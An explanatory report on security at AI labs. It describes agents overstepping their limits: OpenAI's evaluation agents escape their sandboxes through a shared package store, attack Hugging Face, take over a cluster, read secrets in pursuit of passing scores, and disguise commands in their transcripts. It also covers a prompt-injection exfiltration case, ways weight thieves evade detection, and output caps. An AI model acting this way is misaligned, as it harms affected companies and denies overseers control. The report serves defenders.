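AI agents now use labs' internal systems. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands, editing files and reading the results until it finishes or gives up. It can usually access whatever the researcher who started it can, sometimes including model weights, and may use that access in ways the researcher never intended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, attacked another company and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI does not report that they took any weights.

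### What an agent adds to the attack surface

A model only produces text, so a program around it, known as a harness, turns the text into actions. The harness sends the model a task, and the model replies with a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and sends back the output, and the model replies with another command. This may go on for hundreds of rounds. Unless the lab sets things up differently, every command runs under the account of the researcher who started the agent. A storage system then handles the agent's request to open a checkpoint the same way as the researcher's, and logs both under the researcher's name.

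Agents also work too fast for anyone to supervise closely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Five agents that each ran a command every ten seconds for eight hours would run 14,400 commands under one person's name, and that person would read very few of them. The harness can require approval for risky commands, but someone who gets dozens of requests a day may well start approving them without reading them.

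An agent that finds a library missing will often just install it, which gives malicious packages another way in. Agents also read a lot of text from outside the lab, which exposes them to prompt injection, a problem that human users don't really have. A model receives its instructions and its working material as a single stream of text, so it may carry out a sentence phrased as an order in a web page, a bug report or the notes to a dataset.

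### Agents that outsiders steer, and agents that overstep

In prompt injection, an outsider uses the agent to do something its user doesn't want. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the theft of private information as an example. Willison (2026) describes Prompt Armor's demonstration of such a theft against Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool that works with a user's files. By default, the tool could contact only a short list of internet addresses, which should have prevented it from sending files to an attacker. But the list included Anthropic's service, so injected instructions could make the agent upload files to an attacker's account there. A lab's list of permitted addresses could have the same weakness if it includes a code-sharing site or a cloud storage service where anybody can open an account.

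An agent can also overstep with no attacker involved, typically because it can't complete its task the intended way and looks for another. Training may encourage this. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. Another model simulated the result of every command, so the experiment is better evidence of what the trained model would try than of whether it would succeed.

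METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made these deployments highly robust against security measures.

Prompt injection and agents that overstep without being told to need partly different defences. Screening outside text for hidden instructions doesn't stop an agent from overstepping on its own, and an agent trained to respect the limits of its task might still follow a well-written injection. Limiting what the agent can reach helps in both cases, because the limits apply whatever the reason it ran a command.

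One agent's message can also lead another agent to take an unauthorised action. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's systems, then ran it after a second agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. The message had much the same effect as an injected instruction, although no outsider wrote it.

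### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could break into software. To see their full ability, it ran the models without the safeguards that customers' models have. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access and was supposed to work alone.

The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, a package store it ran internally. Mirrors of this kind protect researchers from malicious packages, but many sandboxes could reach the same store, and the store could reach the internet.

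According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents in training runs were leaving each other notes in the store by mid-May, and on 26 May they got onto the internet through it. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store, and on 4 July their heavy use caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the store, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, but agents got back onto the internet the next day.

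METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI, is the best independent account of what followed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which found a shared message board in the package store and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing company.

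Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and stealing weights would not have helped them do that.

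The agents started with Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had accidentally made public. They then ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to check whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

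By then agents had also broken into OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents running a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package store. Agents also took administrator control of a cluster that supported the sandboxes that day, and read 956 secrets from the company's central store of keys and passwords. Some of these secrets belonged to the company's security monitoring tool.

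OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. According to the report, the secrets were read at 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. The agents did much of the damage in the five and a half hours between the alert and the response, a delay that might be respectable against a human intruder. METR did not examine this part of the incident, so the only public account of it is OpenAI's.

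### Which separations failed

OpenAI had intended several barriers between these agents and everything else. The table shows how each one failed.

| What OpenAI meant to keep apart | How the separation failed |
|---|---|
| Agents from one another | Many could write to the same package store, at first with one shared credential |
| Sandboxes from the internet | The store had internet access, and agents got it to make requests for them |
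| Sandboxes from the machines beneath them | Agents used a publicly known flaw in the operating system, which OpenAI had not yet fixed on that machine |
| The cluster from the company's secrets | Machines in the cluster held credentials that opened the central store |
| An old break-in from new agents | A stolen signing key still worked days later, and agents had left a copy where others could read it without a login |

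The package store caused the first two failures. OpenAI had controlled the sandboxes' own connections but let them use the store, which could connect to the outside. Security therefore depended on software that was never designed to contain hostile agents and had flaws, some of them unknown even to its maker.

People also missed several chances to stop the agents. One OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't learn how significant this was. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

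OpenAI already had monitors that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may slightly overstate how well the monitoring would catch the next incident, since OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this one.

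Transcripts of an agent's work can also be unreliable. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile, but a lab can rely less on either by also recording commands and network traffic from outside the sandbox.

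### Did the agents reach any weights?

In its accounts of the incident, OpenAI doesn't mention any theft of weights, and it says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products. It doesn't say whether any of the 956 secrets could have given access to storage that held weights.

The weights may have been out of reach. The cluster that the agents took over supported the virtual machines where agents run commands, and a model's weights normally sit on other servers. Sending terabytes out through the indirect routes the agents were using would also have been slow and conspicuous. But agents with administrator control and hundreds of secrets were well placed to look for a better route, and an intruder who wanted the weights would have looked for one.

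OpenAI locked down the weights of the main model behind the attack and of others in the same family. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing their encryption keys. This may have been meant to prevent theft, to stop staff from running a model that had misbehaved, or both. Even during a company-wide emergency, OpenAI took a while to find every running version of a dangerous model. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with that family, but it then found another checkpoint still in use, which it shut down on 29 July.

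Unlike typical internal users, these agents had hacking tasks and reduced safeguards, and many ran on an unusually persistent model that OpenAI never intended to release. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. A researcher's coding agent is therefore much less likely to attack the lab. But it may have far more access than a sandboxed test agent, so it could do serious damage without bypassing any security controls.

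### What Anthropic changed in August

After its own incidents that summer, Anthropic admitted on 31 August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused external hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal evaluations. Both had resumed before the announcement.

During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for an agent trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests into stronger sandboxes. It searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used configuration errors, but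 none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments, the practice tasks and simulated systems in which models learn by trial and error. Monitoring is harder during training than in an evaluation, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid getting caught. Anthropic therefore adapted the classifier to avoid encouraging this. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer classifier.

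Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use for everyday work. It had not yet finished the controls meant to stop employees from accidentally running less protected agents.

The wider monitoring may have closed some of the gaps Anthropic admitted in its August risk report, such as unmonitored work on sensitive clusters, but the later announcement doesn't mention those clusters. If the gap remains, it is especially concerning because an agent on a sensitive cluster may be closer to valuable data than one on an ordinary laptop. Monitoring after the fact would also detect that an agent had copied weights too late to prevent the copying.

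### Giving an agent less to misuse

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to fix a program that loads training data. If the agent runs under the researcher's account, it could open every repository and checkpoint the researcher can, use any keys saved in the home folder, and contact much of the internet, even though it needs almost none of this access to fix the program.

The lab can start by giving the agent its own identity, a temporary account that names both the agent and the researcher responsible for it. The security team can then tell from the logs which of them opened a file, and can shut out the agent without locking out the researcher. A separate account adds very little work for researchers if the harness creates it automatically.

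A separate identity also makes narrow permissions possible. This agent could be allowed to read one repository and a small sample of the data, and to propose a change that a person must approve. It would have no access to weights. Without such limits, a stolen credential can do as much damage as the unrestricted token in LiteLLM's October break-in.

With narrow permissions, an agent that finds it needs a second repository has to stop and ask, which is annoying for a researcher who left it running overnight. The lab can make these interruptions rarer by preparing standard sets of permissions for common kinds of work. The remaining interruptions are probably worth tolerating, since an agent that can't get what it needs might otherwise look for a way around the restriction instead of asking. For the same reason, Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to confirm that a task is solvable before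 they set it, and to state its limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.

Keys and passwords should also stay out of the agent's reach, in a separate program like the one Anthropic asks its evaluators to use for API keys. The agent could still misuse a key through that program, so the program has to check what each request is for. Keys and passwords should also be kept off the machine that runs the sandbox, because OpenAI's agents found their most powerful credentials after escaping the sandbox.

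Finally, the lab can block all outbound traffic except the connections the task requires. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to do this by default. In the example, the agent would need to reach the model's endpoint, the code repository and a store of approved packages. If a bug report contained instructions to send the researcher's keys to an outside address, the agent would have no keys to send and no connection to that address. It could still insert a harmful line into the code it proposes, so somebody other than the agent has to review the change.

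Blocking direct internet connections isn't enough, since OpenAI's sandboxes had none. OpenAI now also blocks indirect internet access for its high-risk workloads, runs them in virtual machines, and enforces the network limits separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. Research agents that need the web can use a cached service, but only for specific purposes. Anthropic has been retiring shared internal services, which removes some of the indirect routes. A lab has to check where each remaining service can connect and what an agent can make it do, and check again whenever someone adds or reconfigures a service.

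## How would a lab notice an employee or intruder taking weights?

Limits on outbound traffic can fail, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026, so a lab also needs ways to notice someone copying a model. The two main tools are data loss prevention (DLP), which recognises sensitive data and blocks or reports its movement, and anomaly detection, which flags people, machines or programs that depart from their usual behaviour. Together they would probably catch someone who sent several terabytes of unaltered weights to an unfamiliar address. They are much less likely to catch a researcher who already works with weights and copies them slowly or in disguised form.

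No public case directly shows how a lab would notice someone taking weights. In the two best-documented insider cases at AI companies, engineers at Google and xAI took technical documents and source code. Google discovered the main copying about 19 months after it began, and xAI discovered the copying there after 17 days.

### How data loss prevention works

A data loss prevention (DLP) system checks data at the points where it can leave the company. A program on each laptop inspects files when the user uploads them, prints them or copies them to a portable drive. A second program inspects traffic where the company's network meets the internet, and a third scans email and shared documents. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the second program can read it only if the company has set up its laptops to allow the program to decrypt it. When something matches a rule, the system can record it, ask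 the user for a reason or block it.

The simplest rules match patterns in the content. A payment card number has a standard length and a last digit calculated from the others, and many secret keys start with the same few letters. A company can also store fingerprints of passages from its confidential documents, so the system can recognise a few paragraphs pasted into a new file.

Other rules rely on labels such as "confidential", which employees or software attach to files. RAND recommends formal labels, along with technical limits on what people can do with labelled files, at the third of its five security levels for research know-how. It also recommends DLP at that level.

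Destination rules might allow uploads to the company's own storage and block uploads to personal accounts. A web address isn't enough to tell these apart, because personal and company accounts at the same cloud provider often share the same address. The Google engineer used a personal Google Cloud account, and it would have been impractical for Google to block its own cloud service. Volume rules raise an alert when an account sends out more than a set amount of data.

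### Why weights are hard to recognise

Data loss prevention (DLP) tools work best on documents and customer records. A scanner that searches for words or card numbers will find none in a model's weights, which resemble random data in such a scan.

Model weights aren't quite random. In a common 16-bit format, part of each number gives its rough size and the rest gives its exact value. Most weights are close to zero, so the rough sizes fall into a narrow range, and a purpose-built scanner could recognise this. Many weight files also begin with a readable list of the model's layers. But a thief can remove both clues by encrypting the file. If the lab flagged everything that looks random, it would also flag the compressed datasets, videos and encrypted backups that researchers move constantly.

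Fingerprints have a similar weakness, because changing a single weight out of a trillion changes the fingerprint of the whole file. The lab can fingerprint small blocks instead, which would catch a copy that someone has split into pieces. But rounding the weights to four bits changes nearly every block.

Labels tend to disappear when someone converts a model to another format, because the program reads the weights into memory and writes a new file. RAND's fourth level includes a remedy called file tainting, in which the operating system marks any program that has read a sensitive file, then marks whatever that program writes. This could catch a converted or encrypted copy. But it would also mark every chart and table of results from a program that had loaded a model, so the lab would need a safe way to remove the mark from harmless files.

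Volume limits are harder to evade by disguising the data, but a patient thief can stay below them. Suppose a lab raises an alert when an account sends more than 50 gigabytes out of the company in a day. Someone who stays just under that limit needs about 40 days to send two terabytes of weights, or about ten days to send a 500-gigabyte 4-bit version. With a limit of 5 gigabytes, the 4-bit version would take about 100 days, by which time the lab might have a better model. But the lower limit would produce more false alarms from people who share datasets with outside partners.

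A lab should probably monitor both how much data is being transferred and where it is going. Terabyte transfers between a lab's own clusters are routine, so size alone is a weak sign of theft. Few researchers ever need to send a terabyte to an outside address, so the lab could require approval each time.

Even a good detection rule works only on systems the lab monitors. An intruder who uses stolen credentials to download weights directly from cloud storage bypasses the laptops and the office network, so the lab would have to notice the download in the storage provider's access logs.

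### How a system learns what is normal

Anomaly detection, which security companies sell as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), relies on those logs. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Google engineer Linwei Ding describes a fairly typical system. Google recorded when and where employees used their badges, the network addresses they logged in from, and their two-factor logins. Software and human analysts searched this data for suspicious activity. For example, the system would send an alert if someone's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another.

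To detect the theft of weights, a lab also needs records of which account read which checkpoint, how much it read, what jobs it started and where the machines sent data. It should keep these records where the people whose activity they track can't change them.

The software then builds a baseline for each person from several weeks or months of activity, including their usual hours, machines, folders and amounts of data. It usually also compares people with colleagues in similar jobs. New activity gets a higher score the further it departs from the baseline, and a high enough score raises an alert.

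Comparing a person's downloads with their usual amount works well for people with regular habits. If a payments engineer reads between 40 and 60 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte download is about 40 times the normal amount. But a researcher might read almost nothing for a week and then load six terabytes to start an experiment, so a two-terabyte download by that researcher would not stand out.

Researchers also change projects, work through the night before deadlines and try tools that nobody else in the company uses. Their AI agents may read files at three in the morning under their names. A new employee has no baseline. If someone copies a little every week for long enough, the system may come to treat the copying as normal.

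The order of events can be a better sign of theft than the amount of data moved. Researchers usually load a model to run it, so it is suspicious if an account reads a complete checkpoint and no GPU job follows, and more so if a transfer of about the same size then leaves the cluster. Other useful signs are someone's first attempt to open a model outside their own project and the deletion of local logs.

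An intruder who takes over an employee's account may be easier to spot than an employee who steals weights, because the intruder often logs in from a new device and has to search for where the lab keeps the weights. An intruder who uses malware on the employee's own laptop avoids logging in from a new device but still has to search.

### One thief among 3,000 employees

Even an accurate detection system produces mostly false alarms when thieves are rare. Suppose a lab checks the behaviour of each of its 3,000 staff once a week, or 156,000 checks a year, and one employee steals weights during one of those weeks. If the system has a 90% chance of flagging the thief that week and a 1% chance of flagging an innocent person in any given week, it would produce about 1,560 false alarms that year and at most one correct one.

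Even with a system that has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, the lab can expect about 1,560 false alarms a year and 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in 1,700 is real.

One or two analysts could handle thirty alarms a week at two hours each. The greater danger is that, after investigating hundreds of innocent people in a row, they will come to expect an innocent explanation and accept the thief's. If false alarms were spread randomly across the staff, about 41% of employees would come under suspicion at least once a year. In practice, false alarms would fall mainly on researchers, whose work is the least regular.

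The lab can improve these odds a great deal by changing what it checks. The table uses invented but reasonable numbers.

| What the lab checks | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the thief | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 staff | 1,560 | 90% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Only the 150 people who can read weights | 78 | 90% | 1 in 88 |
| The same 150, but only when labelled weights also move somewhere unapproved | 4 | 81% | 1 in 6 |
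| Decoy weights alone | 3 | 30% | 1 in 11 |

Narrower access helps the most in this example. If only 150 people can read the weights, the other 2,850 can't take them without first getting more access, which the lab can watch for separately. False alarms fall by 95% without any improvement in the software.

In the third row, labels remove 95% of the remaining false alarms, because most unusual behaviour has nothing to do with moving weights. They also slightly increase the chance of missing the thief, who may have stripped the label from the file. The example assumes that the label survives nine times out of ten, which is optimistic unless the lab also uses something like file tainting.

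Decoy weights are files that look like a valuable model but that nobody has a reason to open, so any attempt to read one is suspicious, even if the person's behaviour is otherwise normal. A decoy might catch an intruder searching an unfamiliar system, but a researcher who knows which model is real will leave it alone. Backup programs and AI agents exploring the file system may open it by accident, and a decoy convincing enough to fool a thief may also waste an honest researcher's time. Decoys are still a reasonable addition if they are easy to maintain, because they catch some thieves that the other checks miss.

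All of these figures count a theft as noticed even if the lab notices too late to stop it. A thief can send out a whole model in a few hours, so a weekly check would usually find the theft too late. To stop a theft in progress, the lab needs to block transfers automatically when the clearest signs appear, or limit how fast weights can leave so that analysts have time to respond.

### What gave two engineers away

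Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helps GPUs run AI programs efficiently. According to the indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. This helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because the PDFs were new files without the originals' labels or fingerprints.

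The original indictment covered more than 500 files, and a later one covered more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, the systems built around them, and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges don't cover model weights.

Google had data loss prevention (DLP) tools and logged employees' file transfers, but it first noticed Ding when he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December, Google learned from a source other than its monitoring systems that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

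The records needed to catch Ding had therefore existed for months before anyone examined them. Even after the December alert, Google took three weeks to find the earlier uploads, and in that time Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing. A lab could avoid the three-week delay by reviewing a person's full transfer history whenever it confirms one unauthorised upload.

A colleague could also falsify badge records. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be working there. If Ding had logged in from a Chinese IP address at the same time, Google's check for mismatched locations should have raised an alert, but the indictment doesn't mention one.

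A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The theft convictions stand, but Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

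On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also fined him, but reports of the amount differ. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

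Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers, helped train its Grok model and had access to every part of its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential material from his work laptop to storage he controlled. It also alleges that he renamed and compressed the files beforehand and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

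xAI discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of logs from its exfiltration detection software. Deleting the logs on the laptop evidently hadn't removed these. By then Li had been gone for ten days and had signed a certificate saying he had returned everything. A review of his recent transfers on the day he resigned might have found the files while he still worked there. xAI says Li admitted the copying in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, but changed the password to the most important storage account on the day the company confronted him.

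xAI's complaint lists model weights among its trade secrets in general, but its account of what Li took mentions only confidential information and "cutting-edge AI technologies". Courthouse News reports that he allegedly uploaded the company's entire source code, and that OpenAI later withdrew its job offer. Source code could help someone understand or run a stolen model, but it isn't a copy of one.

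In September 2025 a court temporarily barred Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI. Reuters (2025) reports that the order was to last until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. xAI also sued OpenAI, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for the second and final time in June 2026. She had earlier found no sign that OpenAI told or encouraged Li to take the code, the Daily Journal reports. Her rulings on OpenAI don't decide xAI's separate case against Li.

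Both engineers used work laptops and sent relatively small files to personal accounts, the kind of theft DLP was designed to catch. Neither case shows how well a lab would detect someone copying weights from a research cluster. Weights are larger and so harder to move unnoticed, but large transfers are normal on a research cluster. Other thefts may also have succeeded without being discovered. Anthropic's stated security aims exclude sophisticated insiders, which is understandable but not very reassuring.

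### Know-how that leaves in a conversation

Li's experience may have been the most valuable thing he could have brought to a competitor. RAND's July 2026 report on know-how estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months.

Some of these techniques are short enough to describe in conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Data loss prevention (DLP) tools and anomaly detection would have no record of such a conversation to examine. RAND found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

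The experts were most worried about human sources, including employees who reveal secrets without meaning to. RAND adds that internal AI assistants are a newer route for leaks. An assistant that can search the company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secret project to another team, and the logs would show an ordinary question from an authorised user.

A lab can trace leaks with a canary trap, which RAND recommends at its fourth security level. The lab gives different groups slightly different versions of a document, perhaps with one altered number in each. If a number turns up at a competitor, the lab knows which group it came from. But the trap only identifies the source after the secret has leaked, and a researcher may have wasted weeks on an experiment that used the wrong number. The trap also fails if the leaker describes the general idea and leaves out the numbers.

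RAND relies more on compartmentalisation, or dividing know-how among groups so that few people have all of it. At the second level, staff simply make a habit of sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it. At the fourth, the lab encrypts each group's material separately so that other groups can't read it, and at the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret groups. This limits what any one person can leak, even if the lab doesn't notice.

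The law also allows much know-how to move between companies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports Judge Lin's view that asking new hires to talk about their past work isn't the same as encouraging them to steal secrets. According to GDN Online, xAI failed to show that Li had disclosed any of xAI's secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. A researcher who leaves without taking any files can still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge may save a new employer months of work.

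### What monitoring does to trust

To detect leaks of know-how, a lab would have to watch its employees' conversations and private lives. RAND's fourth security level includes surveillance for insider risk, rules about reporting relationships, reviews of what staff publish or post online, and strict limits on foreign travel. The fifth adds on-site living quarters. RAND's experts mostly agreed that such measures were useful against states and very costly, but disagreed about whether they were worth it.

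Monitoring access to weights is much less intrusive. The lab needs to record who opened a checkpoint and where the data went, but it doesn't need to read anyone's messages. It can also hide names from analysts until a second person agrees that an alert deserves investigation, which matters when nearly all alerts concern innocent people.

Someone preparing to report a danger can look like someone preparing to steal weights. Both may open documents outside their usual work, save copies and contact people outside the company. A safety researcher may do all this as part of the job. If staff think the security team will treat such behavior as a leak, they may keep their concerns to themselves.

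Staff who raise concerns may also fear for their jobs. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer, who now heads an AI safety think tank, sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns.

Labs can reduce this fear by writing down which outside contacts are part of a job and what staff may share with them. They can also let employees raise concerns through a channel the security team can't monitor, and have someone outside the employee's chain of command review any case involving a safety complaint. RAND recommends whistleblower reporting and protection at its second level, one level before behavioural monitoring. That seems the right order, because staff who already have a safe way to report problems have less reason to fear the monitoring.

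Trust also affects how many thieves a lab catches. The employee who scanned Ding's badge knew that he wasn't in the office, and colleagues often know things that no log contains. They are more likely to report what they know if they expect the security team to treat people fairly.

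## How can researchers work with weights without being able to copy them?

A lab that relies on detecting theft will sometimes detect it too late. It can instead make the weights hard for anyone to copy, including people with permission to use the model. Under RAND's SL3, even authorised researchers may not read any copy of the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can duplicate it. Instead, they run, train or study the model through a permitted interface that doesn't give them the files.

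This suits most work on a model. Debugging and interpretability are harder, because their usual tools need full access to the weights.

### Three kinds of permitted interface

RAND suggests three kinds of interface: a set of reviewed functions, a server with capped output, and an isolated room. A lab's security team may reject any it considers too weak or add others, but every copy of the weights must be protected by at least one interface.

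With reviewed functions, the researcher's program sends requests to a server that holds the weights, and the server performs only operations that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, the program sends text and receives text back.

Researchers can't fine-tune a model just by exchanging text with it, so RAND proposes two functions for trusted researchers. In a forward pass, the researcher sends the numbers that represent a text, and the server returns the output of the model's last layer. The researcher's program calculates how that output should change and sends back the direction and size of the change as gradients. In a backward pass, the server traces these gradients through the model and returns the corresponding gradients for the input. Together, the two functions let researchers train extra components attached to the model's input or output. Changing the model's own weights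 would require the server to calculate the updates and keep the new version.

Reviewers have to consider what someone could do by calling a function many times. Even if a function returns only one chosen weight per call, a program that called it a million times a second would have all 500 billion weights of a one-terabyte model in six days. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply any loss functions they like. These formulas score how far a model is from its target during training, and an engineer could write one that returns the value of the first weight as its "score", then the second, and so on.

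For sufficiently capable models, SL3 also forbids a separate endpoint that avoids the usual limits and monitoring. This rule is meant to prevent bypasses like the internal setting that turned off both Anthropic's biological filters and the record of what they would have flagged.

A server with capped output gives researchers more freedom, because they can run any code on the machine that holds the weights. In RAND's example, one connection accepts code and data, and another returns at most 400 kilobytes of results an hour. Unlike data loss prevention, the cap works without detecting weights, so encrypting them doesn't help a thief.

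Researchers have to do their analysis on the server and export only the results. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each passing on 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token. The activations for a single token take up 3.2 megabytes and would take eight hours to export, while a table of 1,000 results takes up about four kilobytes and would take less than a minute.

In an isolated room, staff can run any code and look at unlimited output because the computers have no outside connection. The lab disables USB ports and Bluetooth, and guards stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. Researchers can still leave with what they remember or write down, but that is tiny compared with a model, since 100 gigabytes of text would fill about 33 million pages. Hidden devices are the bigger danger, and RAND expects them to become harder to rule out. RAND considers isolated rooms promising for the most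 flexible work, but expensive and difficult to scale.

RAND matches reviewed functions to inference and fine-tuning. The other matches in this table follow from what researchers need to see for each kind of work.

| Work | Suitable interface | What leaves the protected machine |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, including chat and coding agents | Reviewed functions | Text |
| Fine-tuning | Reviewed functions, with new weights kept on the server | Progress figures, and gradients for trusted researchers |
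| Evaluation | Reviewed functions for most tests; a capped server for variants that no endpoint offers | Answers and scores |
| Debugging | A capped server; an isolated room if someone has to inspect a lot of memory | Error messages and short logs |
| Interpretability | A capped server for planned experiments; an isolated room for open-ended exploration | Charts, tables and written findings |

### How much can leak through a cap?

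Whether a cap is low enough depends on how many people can send data out and how much of the model a thief needs. A server that sends out 400 kilobytes an hour all year releases about 3.5 gigabytes, which is 0.35% of a one-terabyte model and well below RAND's example limit of 1% a year. The hourly rate is about nine times RAND's estimate of how fast a person can read, so it should be enough for written results.

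RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month to use as they wish, and fixing the number of accounts at, for example, 50. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take the whole terabyte, but fifty together could take 600 gigabytes a year, 60 times the example limit of 1%. The lab therefore has to cap the total as well as each account. To stay within the limit, fifty researchers could have only about 17 megabytes each a month.

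The table compares these limits and the stricter kind of cap RAND requires at SL4. The last column assumes a thief needs only 100 gigabytes for a useful copy.

| Limit on output | Amount in a year | Share of 1 TB | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 285 years | 29 years |
| RAND's example total for SL3 | 10 GB | 1% | 100 years | 10 years |
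| One account at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 83 years | 8 years |
| RAND's example total for SL4 | 50 GB | 5% | 20 years | 2 years |
| Fifty accounts at 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 20 months | 2 months |

The 100-gigabyte assumption is reasonable because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. If this model has 16-bit weights, its four-bit version is 250 gigabytes. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each token. RAND thinks a thief who took perhaps a quarter of such a model might still get dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the four-bit version is 62.5 gigabytes, one-sixteenth of the original. Because thieves may find more ways to shrink the model, RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size.

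Fifty researchers are unlikely to collude, but one intruder who took over the system that manages the quotas could use all fifty accounts and have a useful copy in two months.

RAND's example numbers aren't fully consistent. If a lab applies the 1% limit to the useful size of 100 gigabytes, all of its researchers together can export only one gigabyte a year, and a single server exporting 400 kilobytes an hour would use that up in about 104 days. It may be more practical for a lab to decide how long the model will be worth stealing and set a total export limit so that exporting a useful copy would take much longer than that.

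Small leaks could also matter more in the future. RAND says it is unclear whether 1% of a model's weights would be useful to anyone, but that this could change. A thief who already has the original model could get a fine-tuned version by taking only its LoRA file, which may be less than 1% of the model's size. And if models of a few gigabytes become dangerous, output caps may stop working.

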